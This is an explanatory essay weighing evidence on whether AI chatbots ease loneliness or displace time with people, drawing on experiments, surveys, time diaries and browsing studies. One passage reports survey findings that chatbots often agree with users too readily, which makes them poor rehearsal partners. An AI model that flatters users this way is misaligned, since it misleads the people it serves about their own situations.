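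Part of the idea might still apply to chatbots. Many people find it easier to write about something personal than to say it aloud, and finding the words with a chatbot could make it easier to tell a friend later. But the user still has to contact the friend, whereas someone using instant messaging is already writing to them.

### Fifteen minutes with a caring chatbot

Julian De Freitas, who studies marketing at Harvard Business School, and three co-authors produced the best-known evidence that chatbots comfort people. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas became interested in the subject while working on a case study of Replika, a companion app whose investors said it made users less lonely.

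In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. One group messaged Jessie, a chatbot that ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, and was instructed to be a talkative companion. A second group used the same chatbot but believed it was a person. The other three groups messaged another participant, watched YouTube, or did nothing, which meant staying away from devices, people and pets. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

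| How people spent the 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 34 | 27 | −7 |
| Chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 43 | 33 | −10 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38 | 31 | −7 |
| YouTube | 37 | 32 | 29 | −3 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41 | 46 | +5 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as another person did, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. The drop after watching YouTube was small enough to be due to chance.

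The groups were small and started at different levels of loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people and excluded about half for failing comprehension checks, although the results held when they included them. Among people who were led to expect a person but got the chatbot, they analysed only the 37 percent who believed they were talking to a person, so that group is a poor comparison for the others.

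### What the chatbot replaced

In the experiment, the chatbot's effect on loneliness depends on which activity it replaces. Suppose a woman talks to the chatbot for 15 minutes that she would have spent doing nothing. Judging by the table, she ends up about 12 points less lonely than otherwise, because the chatbot lowers her loneliness by 7 points and doing nothing would have raised it by 5. If she would have watched YouTube instead, she ends up about 4 points less lonely, and if she would have talked to another person, she ends up no less lonely.

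Doing nothing is the least realistic of these alternatives, since the diaries that Wallsten analysed showed little time spent just relaxing and thinking. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people which technologies they used to cope with loneliness, the most common answers were social media and YouTube, and nobody mentioned an AI companion. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a 2026 Gallup poll in which six in ten people aged 15 to 22 said they often or always scroll through online content when lonely. For many people, then, the 4-point gain over YouTube is probably closest to the benefit they would get from a chatbot, though it is much less certain than the 12-point gain over doing nothing.

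The comparison with a person may favour the chatbot, because the person was a stranger doing the same paid task. An old friend might have helped more, and could have rung again the next day to ask how things were going.

The researchers chose what each group did and asked everyone to avoid other social activity during the 15 minutes. They did not measure whether anyone saw more or less of other people afterwards, and the experiments are consistent with either. De Freitas and colleagues note that loneliness prompts people to seek company. Someone who feels better after talking to a chatbot may therefore no longer feel the need to ring a friend, but feeling less miserable can also make it easier to ring one.

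### A week of conversations

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the effect lasted with repeated use. For a week, 314 people talked for 15 minutes a day to a newer version of the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could remember earlier conversations. Another 362 people only reported how lonely they felt each day.

Average loneliness fell from 37 to 31 during the daily 15-minute conversation, with the sharpest drop on the first day. After the conversation, users were clearly less lonely than the comparison group on four of the seven days. On the other three days, the gap was 3 to 4 points and could have been chance. Loneliness also declined over the week in both groups, but no faster among chatbot users, so the relief did not appear to build up. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes these reductions as "momentary".

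The chatbot's manner made a large difference. In another experiment, with 1,381 people, a caring chatbot reduced loneliness by 9 points, a formal assistant by 2, and one that could only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar not at all. All three ran on the same model. People felt much more "heard" by the caring one, and this explained most of its advantage. An ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT probably falls between the caring chatbot and the formal one, so the results for a specially designed companion may overstate how much chatbots reduce loneliness for most users.

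According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's summary of a seminar, De Freitas also reported that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than writing a journal did, and that the loneliest people benefited most. If so, chatbots help the people the supplement view is most concerned with. The loneliest people's greater improvement may be partly statistical, though, because people who score unusually high on one measurement tend to score lower on the next, whatever they do in between.

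Trials lasting weeks have been less favourable. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes one in which a chatbot did no better than a one-sentence journal. Fréget, Reshef and Senik found in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* that daily personal conversations with AI made people lonelier.

### Who uses chatbots for company

The supplement view also depends on who uses chatbots for company. In May 2026, researchers at Elon University surveyed 1,000 American adults who were AI companion users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) defines these users as people who used a chatbot at least occasionally and had used AI for at least one of seven social or emotional purposes. By this definition, 27 percent of American adults online are companion users.

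The definition is broad because amusing oneself is one of the seven purposes. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the university's main report on the survey, shows that 66 percent of these users had used AI for entertainment in the past six months, while 20 percent had used it when lonely. In the same report, 38 percent agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone. Depending on the question, roughly 5 to 10 percent of American adults online turn to chatbots because they are lonely.

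Some respondents closely fit the view that chatbots add company where there was little. One described living "a very isolated life" because of health problems and relying on AI for company. Another wrote, "I have no friends." The claim about empty hours also has some support, since 39 percent of users had turned to AI when bored or while doing something else, such as cooking.

When asked whom they would generally rather have a conversation with, 59 percent of AI companion users chose friends and family, 11 percent chose AI and 27 percent valued both equally. Only 6 percent said their chatbot sometimes discourages them from talking with others. Supporters of the view that chatbots add company can reasonably infer that most users treat them as an addition to their friends.

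But people who prefer human company don't necessarily spend their time with others. A woman may much prefer talking to her sister and still tell ChatGPT a story at midnight that she might otherwise have saved for their next call. This can happen even if the chatbot does nothing to discourage her from talking to her sister.

Elon also found that 39 percent of the companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people. If they would otherwise have kept these things to themselves, the chatbot did not replace a conversation with a person. One respondent tells a chatbot about being depressed but puts on "a fake smile" for friends and family. The chatbot may be this person's only available listener, or it may make it easier to keep hiding the depression from people who could help.

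Gallup and a research lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 young people in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and about 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the other 7 percent or so had used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of those who had, so most young companion users have a close friend they see in person. The view that chatbots add company where there was little may fit particular evenings for these users, but it does not fit their lives as a whole.

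The young people who used AI as a companion were also lonelier than the others, and those with online-only friends were more likely to use it this way. According to Gault, Gallup's researchers warned that these patterns "do not establish whether AI companionship supplements or substitutes for human relationships". Nor could they tell whether loneliness led young people to AI or AI use made them lonelier. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* similarly reports that, among people with small social networks, intense chatbot use was associated with lower wellbeing, especially when they had come to the chatbot for company. This casts some doubt on the claim that isolated people benefit most, but people who were already struggling may have used chatbots more.

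Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 72 percent had used an AI companion. The survey has been used to support the displacement view. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) quotes the group's founder, James Steyer, describing a generation that is replacing human connection. One of the researchers told Education Week (2025) that the 72 percent figure may be too high because some teenagers may have misunderstood the term "AI companion".

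*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), the full report on the survey, found that 80 percent of teenagers who used AI companions spent more time with real friends than with the chatbots. This figure compares two amounts of time at one moment and doesn't show whether either had changed. A boy who used to spend 15 hours a week with friends, and now spends 12 with them and 3 with a chatbot, would still be among the 80 percent. For the same reason, the survey doesn't show that teenagers are replacing friends with chatbots.

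### Practising for a real conversation

The third claim, that chatbots help people approach others, is the only one that predicts more human contact. One of Elon's respondents had asked a chatbot how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson. Of the companion users, 53 percent said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 17 percent had used it in the past six months to act out situations they might face.

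Robb and Mann found that 39 percent of teenagers who used companions had applied social skills in real life that they had practised with a chatbot. Girls reported this more often than boys (45 percent against 34 percent). The most common skill was starting a conversation (18 percent), followed by giving advice (14 percent) and expressing emotions (13 percent). Yet only 18 percent of users gave conversation or social practice as a reason for using companions. Some teenagers may have picked up skills without meaning to, or the question may have led them to credit the chatbot with skills they would have learned anyway.

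Adults also describe this kind of practice. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) combined interviews with 15 people and an analysis of Reddit posts over time. The interviews suggested that companions offered "social rehearsal" but carried a risk of withdrawal from other people. The Reddit analysis linked companion use to posts that focused more on relationships, but also to more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

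Chatbots may also be poor practice partners if they agree too readily, and 35 percent of Elon's respondents said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. Someone who has rehearsed a complaint about the washing-up with such a chatbot is not ready for a flatmate who blames her for the mess. She may not even raise it with the flatmate. Ibrahim and colleagues found that an agreeable chatbot can leave people feeling that they have already talked enough.

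## How much time chatbots take, and why the figures disagree

Chatbots may not displace much if people use them for only a few minutes a day. The average American adult spends 16 minutes a day on AI chatbots and similar tools, according to a forecast by the market research firm EMARKETER in *Generative AI is the fastest-growing screen time activity*. People who use these tools average over 30 minutes. If both figures are right, no more than about half of American adults use them. AI takes less time than any other medium the firm tracks (traditional radio takes nearly 80 minutes), but the time spent on it is growing the fastest.

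EMARKETER (2026) estimates these minutes from other firms' figures, company reports, interviews, its own research, and trends in media use and device ownership, rather than measuring them directly. It counts time spent with ChatGPT, Character.AI and Google's AI Mode on any device, including at work. It excludes assistants built into other services, such as Meta AI in Facebook, and the AI summaries above ordinary search results, so reading a summary instead of opening several websites adds nothing to the estimate.

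EMARKETER also reports that time on desktop and laptop computers is growing again after 15 years of decline, entirely because of AI. Chatbot use must therefore be replacing something besides other computer use, though that could just be searches people used to do on their phones.

### What tracking software records

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, used tracking software to follow 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026. Its *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) shows that a third of them opened ChatGPT at least once. Those who did spent an average of 1 hour 3 minutes on it over the 28 days, or just over two minutes a day. They opened it about 45 times, usually for a minute or two. By comparison, Snapchat users in the study spent 87 minutes a day on Snapchat.

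These figures are probably too low. The software ran on only one device for most of the children, and it could not run on Chromebooks or Amazon Fire tablets. The study also left out school devices, which children may use for homework.

British figures put a rough upper limit on time spent in ChatGPT's smartphone app. The *Online Market Overview* (2025) from UKOM, which oversees the industry's online audience figures, reports that 17.5 million people aged 15 and over used ChatGPT in December 2025, a third of everyone that age online. ChatGPT was not among the ten smartphone apps with the most minutes of use. Gmail came tenth with about 4.5 billion minutes, so the ChatGPT app must have had fewer. That works out to an average of at most about 8 minutes a day across all ChatGPT users.

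The British limit doesn't contradict the American estimate of over 30 minutes among users, because it covers only one app on one kind of device, while the American estimate covers many tools on all devices. EMARKETER's analysts think people find AI much more convenient on a computer. The American figure is also more recent. Still, a typical user would have to use AI a lot outside the phone app to reach 30 minutes.

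Much of that use may be at work. *AI Usage Statistics* (2025), from the digital advertising trade body IAB UK, shows that 44 percent of the time British people spent on AI tools in August 2025 fell between 9 a.m. and 5:30 p.m. But ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that more than 70 percent of messages on consumer accounts were unrelated to work. Both can be true because people ask personal questions during office hours, the second figure leaves out business accounts, and a work message may take longer than a personal one. Neither figure shows how much AI time replaces leisure.

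### The average and the heavy user

An average of 30 minutes could describe ten people who each use a chatbot for half an hour, or one person who uses it for two hours and nine who average 20 minutes. In the second group, the heavy user accounts for 40 percent of the time and is the most likely to have given up another activity.

Use seems to be uneven. IAB UK reports that 67 percent of people aged 15 to 24 used AI tools in September 2025, but only 24 percent used them every day. Ofcom warns that averages for children should be treated with caution because the time they spend on many services varies so much. The quarter of children who spent the most time online averaged 6 hours 42 minutes a day across all services, compared with 51 minutes for the quarter who spent the least.

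Companion users are especially hard to separate out in these totals. The British AI category includes ChatGPT, a tool for transcribing meetings, Character.AI and several apps for virtual friends or partners. ChatGPT accounted for 76 percent of the category's time in January 2026, so the companion apps had less than a quarter. If only a small number of people use them, each could still be spending hours a day on them. Some people also use ChatGPT for company.

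### Where a time diary records a chatbot

The American Time Use Survey has no category for time spent with chatbots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Coding Rules* (2025) requires coders to classify computer use by its purpose, so paying a bill online counts as managing money. If someone gives no purpose, or says it was for leisure, coders record the time as "computer use for leisure".

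The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon* (2025) includes MySpace and Amazon's Alexa in its examples, but no AI chatbot. It classifies the Alexa examples by purpose, so ordering groceries through Alexa counts as grocery shopping and calling one's mother counts as a telephone call. By the same logic, chatbot use would probably be spread across many categories.

| What someone does with a chatbot | Where the survey would probably record it |
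|---|---|
| Drafts a report for their job | Work |
| Gets help with an essay for a degree | Education |
| Compares the prices of two cars | Shopping |
| Looks into the history of their town and calls it research | Reading |
| Chats for company and describes it as using the computer | Computer use for leisure |
| Says they were "talking", with nobody there and no mention of a phone | Not enough detail to classify |
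| Asks about an actor while watching a film | Television |
| Asks for a recipe on the bus | Travel |

In the last two rows, the chatbot is not the main activity. If people can't say which activity was the main one, the survey records the first one they mentioned, except that travel always takes priority. People also have little reason to mention a two-minute visit to ChatGPT when describing an entire day, even if they were doing nothing else at the time.

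A conversation with a chatbot should never count as socialising, because that category in the survey covers only contact in person. If a man spends an evening with a chatbot instead of a friend, his diary would correctly show less socialising and more computer use, but not what he used the computer for.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines leisure computer use with games in its published tables, and reports that this category grew from 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025. Some of the increase could come from chatbot use, but the category also includes video games, board games and social media.

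### Counting the same minute twice

Market estimates have the opposite problem. If someone uses a phone for an hour while watching television, EMARKETER counts an hour for each. This is how it can report that Americans spend 13.5 hours a day with media. Adding the nine hours of sleep and 3.3 hours of work in the time diaries brings the total to nearly 26 hours, not counting meals.

Suppose a woman watches television for an hour and, while still watching, spends ten minutes asking a chatbot about the programme. The diary survey would record 60 minutes of television and no chatbot use. The market estimate would count 60 minutes of television and ten of chatbot use. The chatbot has not displaced any viewing time, which the diary correctly shows, but the diary misses the chatbot use. The market estimate includes it, but a reader could think the ten minutes might have come from some other activity.

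### What people remember

Many studies of chatbots and social life rely on people's estimates of their own chatbot use. If these estimates are as poor as the ones Parry and colleagues examined for other media, their correlation with actual use is only about 0.38. Errors this large make any effect harder to detect and tend to make it look smaller than it is.

Suppose researchers compare people who say they use a chatbot for two hours a day with people who say ten minutes. Some people in the first group have overestimated and some in the second have underestimated, so the real gap between the groups is less than 110 minutes. Any effect on time with friends comes from the real gap, but the researchers divide that effect by the reported gap. Their displacement ratio, the minutes with friends lost per minute of chatbot use, is therefore too low.

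If the errors are random and the device records are accurate, the size of this bias depends on r, the correlation between reported and actual minutes:

estimated ratio = r² × true ratio

With r at 0.38, r² is about 0.14, so the estimated ratio is a seventh of the true one. If each half hour with a chatbot reduced socialising by three minutes, the estimate from a survey would be less than half a minute. Correlations shrink less, because they are multiplied by r rather than r². A true correlation of −0.30 between chatbot use and time with friends would appear as −0.11, which a small survey could easily miss.

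Other kinds of error can make an effect look larger. If everyone reported half their real use, the estimated ratio would be twice the true one. If lonely people remembered more of their chatbot use than other people did, a survey could link chatbots to loneliness even if lonely people used them no more than anyone else. Strong correlations in surveys can therefore mislead, just as weak ones are poor evidence that chatbots displace little.

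### What 16 minutes could displace

The table below estimates how much socialising people would lose to chatbots under three assumptions. It uses the 2025 diaries as a baseline, with 310 minutes of leisure a day, including 35 minutes of socialising. The lowest estimate uses Wallsten's ratio of 0.05 for online leisure. The middle one assumes that chatbot time reduces every kind of leisure by the same proportion, and the highest assumes that all chatbot time comes out of socialising.

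| Chatbot use per day | Socialising lost at a ratio of 0.05 | Lost if all leisure shrinks in proportion | Lost if all the time comes from socialising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes (average adult) | 0.8 minutes (2%) | 1.8 minutes (5%) | 16 minutes (46%) |
| 30 minutes (typical user) | 1.5 minutes (4%) | 3.4 minutes (10%) | 30 minutes (86%) |
| 120 minutes (heavy user) | 6 minutes (17%) | 13.5 minutes (39%) | all 35 minutes, plus 85 of something else |

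The average adult could lose anywhere from under a minute to nearly half of their socialising time, depending on what chatbot use replaces. Measuring chatbot time more accurately would not narrow that range much. For someone who uses chatbots for two hours a day, even the middle assumption about what that use replaces implies a large loss.

The highest figures are unlikely, since some chatbot time replaces work, household tasks or web searches. If only half of the 16 minutes came from leisure, the middle figure for the average adult would fall to 0.9 minutes. The 35 minutes of socialising also leave out a lot of human contact, because a family dinner counts as eating, and phone calls and texts have their own category. Someone who lost half of that socialising would therefore lose less than half of their total time with other people.

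Socialising also tends to come in long stretches. On an average day in 2025, only 30 percent of people socialised as a main activity, and those who did spent nearly two hours on it. A loss of 1.8 minutes a day might therefore mean one fewer two-hour visit every nine weeks. If chatbots do reduce contact, it may be in this way, since few people would end a visit two minutes early to use one.

The American Time Use Survey could not easily detect so small a change from one year to the next. It collects about 6,100 diaries a year. Even if everyone who socialised did so for the same length of time, the margin of error on a year-to-year change would be about plus or minus 1.9 minutes. The real margin is wider because the time people spend socialising varies.

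### Twenty years of less socialising

Pandey, in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, reports that Americans' average time socialising fell from 45 to 35 minutes a day over 20 years. Among people aged 15 to 24, it fell from an hour to 35 minutes. Young people are also keen users of AI, at least in Britain, but that doesn't establish that chatbots caused the decline.

But the decline began long before chatbots became popular. The average had already fallen to 41 minutes in 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the other six minutes of the ten-minute decline disappeared at a steady rate between 2015 and 2025, about eight minutes had gone before ChatGPT existed. The rate may not have been steady, though, because the pandemic kept people apart starting in 2020. Pandey lists other possible causes, including smartphones,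 remote work, food delivery, more comfortable homes and the closure of libraries, cafés and churches.

The size of the decline is also hard to explain with chatbots. To account for all six minutes lost since 2015, each of the 16 minutes that Americans now spend with AI would have to displace 0.38 minutes of socialising, more than seven times Wallsten's ratio for online leisure. Chatbots may still have contributed a minute or two to the decline in the last few years, on top of the other causes.

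A contribution that small would be hard to detect in the data. A government shutdown stopped the survey for six weeks in autumn 2025, so the figures for the whole quarter come from diaries for mid-November and December. That period includes Thanksgiving and Christmas, and people recorded more socialising that quarter, 41 minutes a day, than in the rest of the year. If the missing weeks were more like the rest of the year, the annual figure for socialising is about a minute too high.

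The national average could also hide serious losses among a few people. If one American in fifty gave up all face-to-face socialising for a chatbot, and nobody else changed their habits, the average would fall by only 0.7 minutes.

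## Whether the time saved goes to leisure or to more work

If chatbots save people time, that time could go to friends, entertainment or more work. The results of two large American studies seem to conflict. In browsing records from home computers, households that started using ChatGPT spent much more time on leisure sites. In time diaries, people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure.

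### Browsing at home

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, analysed browsing on home computers in over 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Comscore, a media measurement company, had recruited the households and installed tracking software on their computers. By the end of 2024, about 16 percent of these households had used ChatGPT at least once.

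The researchers had a language model sort about 160,000 websites by purpose. "Productive" sites cover unpaid tasks such as shopping, studying and job hunting, while "leisure" sites include games, social media and streaming. Sites that serve both purposes, such as YouTube, are labeled mixed. These labels are rough. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* points out that Google counts as productive even when someone is looking for cat videos. ChatGPT also counts as productive, so time spent chatting to it for company would not be recorded as leisure.

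A simple comparison of adopters with other households could mislead, since someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites. Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrument, which is something that makes adoption more likely but affects later changes in browsing in no other way. Their instrument came from what each household did online in 2021, before ChatGPT existed:

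1. A language model listed the five main activities on each website and judged which of them ChatGPT could perform or help with. It chose all five for Wikipedia and none for Facebook or Netflix.
2. The researchers calculated each household's exposure, meaning the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five activities.
3. They checked that exposure predicted adoption. A household one standard deviation higher in exposure was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024.
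4. They measured how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024. The same difference in exposure went with about 4 percent more leisure browsing.
5. They attributed that entire 4 percent to the extra 2.5 households in every 100 that had adopted ChatGPT.

Because so few households account for the whole difference, the estimated effect on each one is large:

effect of adopting = effect of exposure on leisure browsing ÷ effect of exposure on adoption = 0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5

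The result is on a logarithmic scale, where 1.5 means about 4.5 times as much leisure browsing.

The estimated effect on leisure browsing is causal only if browsing habits in 2021 influenced later changes in leisure browsing through ChatGPT alone. Blank and colleagues compared households of similar age, income and region, and adjusted for the broad types of site they visited. In the year before ChatGPT's release, browsing changed in much the same way in more and less exposed households. The gap in leisure browsing opened mainly in 2024, when more households were adopting ChatGPT. Both findings support the method, but they don't rule out every other explanation. For example, a student who spent much of 2021 on homework sites and graduated in 2023 might then have had more time for games. Her leisure browsing would rise even if she never used ChatGPT, and a check on the year before its release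 would miss this.

### How large the change was

The table shows adopters' browsing time in 2024 as a multiple of what each method predicts it would have been without ChatGPT.

| Type of site | Estimate using the instrument | Simple comparison with non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 4.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Productive | 1.0 times | 1.7 times |
| Mixed | 0.8 times (could be chance) | 1.5 times |
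| All sites | 3.5 times | 1.7 times |

In the instrumental-variable estimate, leisure sites' share of browsing time rose by 31 percentage points and productive sites' share fell by 21. In the simple comparison, the productive share rose by 1 point. Job loss and similar events could explain why the two results differ, but the finding that ChatGPT shifts browsing towards leisure depends entirely on the instrumental-variable estimate.

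To convert these proportions into minutes, suppose a household browses for 100 minutes a day, divided roughly as households' browsing was in 2021, with 55 minutes on productive sites, 27 on mixed sites and at most 18 on leisure. By these estimates, after adopting ChatGPT it would spend about 81 minutes on leisure, 55 on productive sites and 20 on mixed ones, or 156 in total. The separate estimate for all sites implies 350 minutes. The two totals differ partly because the estimates are imprecise and partly because the method measures proportional changes, so a household that goes from one minute of leisure browsing to five counts as much as one that goes from an hour to five hours.

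The margins of error are wide. The 95 percent range for leisure sites runs from about 1.1 to 18 times as much browsing. For productive sites, the central estimate is no change, but the range runs from roughly a third to nearly three times as much. Among low-income households, the same method gives a 93-fold increase in leisure browsing, which is hardly credible.

The study may also overstate the effect because its records leave out anyone who used ChatGPT only on a phone. If they left out half of the households whose exposure led them to adopt ChatGPT, the true effect on leisure browsing would be about 2.1 times rather than 4.5. The study gives reasonable evidence that ChatGPT increased leisure browsing on home computers, but not of how large the increase was.

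### Where the extra leisure came from

In an earlier draft, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025) concluded that households spent less time on productive activities after adopting ChatGPT. In the March 2026 version, they concluded that productive time did not change and only its share of browsing fell. They also measured exposure over the calendar year 2021 instead of July 2021 through June 2022.

The revision matters because a fall in productive browsing would have been direct evidence of saved time. Since productive browsing didn't change, the researchers have to infer the saving from a model of how households divide their time. They used rainfall to see how people divide their browsing when they spend longer online for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. When rain increases total browsing by 10 percent, leisure browsing rises by about 14 percent and productive browsing by about 9 percent. By that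 pattern, productive browsing should have nearly tripled when leisure browsing rose 4.5-fold.

Since productive browsing did not rise, Blank and colleagues infer that ChatGPT made it 76 to 176 percent more efficient. A gain of 100 percent would mean getting twice as much done in the same time. But the estimate depends on assumptions about how much ChatGPT also improves leisure browsing and how quickly people lose interest in doing more of an activity. Across all the assumptions they tried, the gain ranges from 1 to 176 percent.

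Other evidence suggests that ChatGPT helps with chores. In the half hours when households used it, they spent 80 percent of their browsing time on productive sites, about 25 percentage points more than similar households that never used it. Search engines' share of browsing also fell by 18 percentage points after households adopted ChatGPT, as expected under the efficiency view.

But even if ChatGPT made chores faster, people did not make time for extra leisure browsing by cutting back on productive browsing. In the example above, the household's total browsing grew by 56 minutes a day, so that time had to come from activities away from the home computer. Perhaps people watched Netflix on a laptop instead of a television, or spent less time on the phone to their insurer. They may also have slept less or seen less of their friends.

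The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research nevertheless reports in *AI's big productivity boost?* that ChatGPT users spent more time on Instagram, Netflix or "relaxing with friends". Browsing records leave out phone apps and everything offline, so they can't show time with friends. Even online, the clearest increase was in games, whose share rose by 10 points, while social media's share did not change measurably. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers discourage using the findings to draw conclusions about people's unpaid hours overall.

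### Longer hours in exposed occupations

Time diaries include the offline hours that browsing records miss. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses American Time Use Survey diaries from 2004 to 2023. Its main sample of 124,385 people aged 16 to 65 excludes the technology sector, to focus on workers who use AI rather than those who develop it.

To study ChatGPT, they compared 2022 with 2023, using 8,148 diaries. They ranked occupations by how much ChatGPT could help with their tasks, then checked whether working hours changed more in the higher-ranked ones. Compared with people in an occupation a quarter of the way up the ranking, those in one three quarters of the way up gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost 3.85 hours of leisure, a little over half an hour a day in each case. The 95 percent range for the increase in work is about 0.9 to 6.6 hours a week.

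These changes are relative, so they could also come from people in less exposed occupations working less. Emory Business (2025) describes the result as 3.5 extra hours a week for someone who moves into a highly exposed job. But each person filled in only one diary, so the survey data don't track anyone from one job to another.

For the longer period from 2004, Jiang and colleagues measured occupations' exposure to AI by comparing job descriptions with AI patents. Management analysts ranked near the top and barbers near the bottom. The same step up the ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work and 1.55 fewer hours of leisure a week. When the researchers compared each occupation only with itself over time, the differences fell to 1.15 more hours of work and 0.95 fewer hours of leisure.

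### Which leisure shrank

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the lost leisure was mainly time away from screens, including socialising. The table shows their 2004 to 2023 estimates, converted to minutes a week, for the same rise in the exposure ranking within an occupation.

| Leisure activity | Change per week | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Television, games and leisure computing | −3 minutes | Could easily be chance |
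| Eating, sleep and personal care beyond seven hours a day | −30 minutes | Borderline |
| Relaxing, listening to music, travelling and similar | −15 minutes | Clearer |
| Socialising | −12 minutes | Could easily be chance |
| Hobbies, reading and sport | +3 minutes | Could easily be chance |

Time away from screens fell by 54 minutes, and more than half of that came out of eating, sleep and personal care. The change in socialising could be anywhere from about 37 minutes less to 13 minutes more. An October 2025 summary of the study by Jiang and colleagues says the lost leisure came out of socialising, which is a stronger claim than the December 2025 draft supports.

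We can also learn little about chatbots from the breakdown, because ChatGPT existed for only about one of the 20 years. For most of that time, the patents covered technology such as handwriting recognition and targeted news feeds. People in more exposed occupations also spent slightly more time on civic activities, such as volunteering and going to church, contrary to Putnam's worry about declining community life.

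### Exposure without much use

A worker in an exposed occupation may never have used ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues cite a Pew survey from July 2023 in which only 12 percent of employed Americans had used ChatGPT for work. If use was 25 percentage points higher in the more exposed of two occupations, users alone could explain a gap of 3.75 hours a week only if each of them worked 15 hours more a week, which is implausible.

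Longer hours among people who didn't use ChatGPT could account for some of the difference, for example if managers expected everyone to work faster because the tool existed. But other changes in 2023, such as employers calling staff back from remote work, could also have affected office jobs more than manual ones. Jiang and colleagues adjusted for changes in each state and industry, but this could miss a change that affected only some occupations within an industry. The relative rise in working hours is therefore fairly good evidence that exposed jobs changed after 2022, but weaker evidence that chatbots were the cause.

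Still, there are good reasons to think AI could lengthen the working day. If it makes an hour of work more valuable, employers may want more hours, and employees may find extra hours more worthwhile. Software that tracks staff can also push them to do more. Among jobs that people can do remotely, those more exposed to AI monitoring had working weeks about 2.2 hours longer after 2020. Self-employed people, who have no boss to monitor them, showed no such pattern. Bargaining power mattered too. The link between AI and longer hours was weaker where employers competed hardest for staff, falling by about half on one measure of competition and disappearing on another.

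Workers may also take the time they save as leisure without leaving work early. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports almost no correlation between the time workers saved with AI and changes in their output, because they took most of the gain as leisure on the job. Someone who finishes a report early and spends half an hour reading the news at her desk would probably still record that half hour as work in a time diary. Blank and colleagues would miss it too, because they excluded work computers. If she spent the half hour talking to a colleague instead, AI would have increased her contact with people, but neither study would have recorded it.

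### How both results could be true

Many chores at home have a natural limit, so a woman who uses ChatGPT to finish her tax return an hour early can watch a film. At work, there is usually another client or report, and her employer has a say in how she uses the time she saves. ChatGPT could therefore give her more leisure at home but also lengthen her workday.

The findings about screens are also compatible. If someone watches a film on a laptop instead of a television, their leisure browsing rises but their total screen time stays the same. The two studies also cover different people, since retired people and students can adopt ChatGPT at home without having a job whose hours it might lengthen.

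The diaries cover evenings as well as office hours, but Jiang and colleagues used them to compare occupations with one another. This comparison can't show whether the average person gained or lost leisure because of chatbots. If a management analyst and a barber both save half an hour a week on household paperwork, that saving doesn't appear in the difference between them.

A first test would be to extend the comparison of occupations to the diaries for 2024 and 2025, when many more people used AI. If chatbots lengthened the working day, the gap between more and less exposed occupations should have kept growing. If the gap closed again, the cause was more likely something specific to 2023.

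To settle the question, researchers would need diaries that cover both work and home, along with records of the same people's chatbot use on phones and computers. An employer could give a chatbot to randomly chosen teams first and to the others months later, with everyone keeping diaries throughout. The trial would have to be large to detect changes in contact with people, because most people don't socialise as a main activity on any given day. Detecting a difference of 12 minutes a week would take at least 15,000 people in each group if each kept a diary for one day, though a few thousand might be enough if each kept one every day for a week.

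## Whether companion use reduces human contact or follows from its absence

People who use chatbots for company tend to be lonelier and to see less of other people, which could reflect either displacement or selection. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening may have stopped going to the pub because of it, or he may have started using the chatbot after his friends moved away.

A single survey can't show whether companion use reduced people's human contact or followed from its absence. Randomised trials can, but they are short. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the longer trials, which followed 981 people for four weeks and found no significant effects of the types of chatbot and conversation they were assigned. Evidence on slower effects comes mostly from panel studies.

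### How a panel can show which came first

With two surveys some months apart, researchers can estimate two relationships:

loneliness later = a × loneliness earlier + b × chatbot use earlier

chatbot use later = c × chatbot use earlier + d × loneliness earlier

If chatbots make people lonelier, b should be positive. If loneliness leads people to chatbots, d should be positive. Both can be true at once. The same method works for hours spent with friends, except that b and d should be negative.

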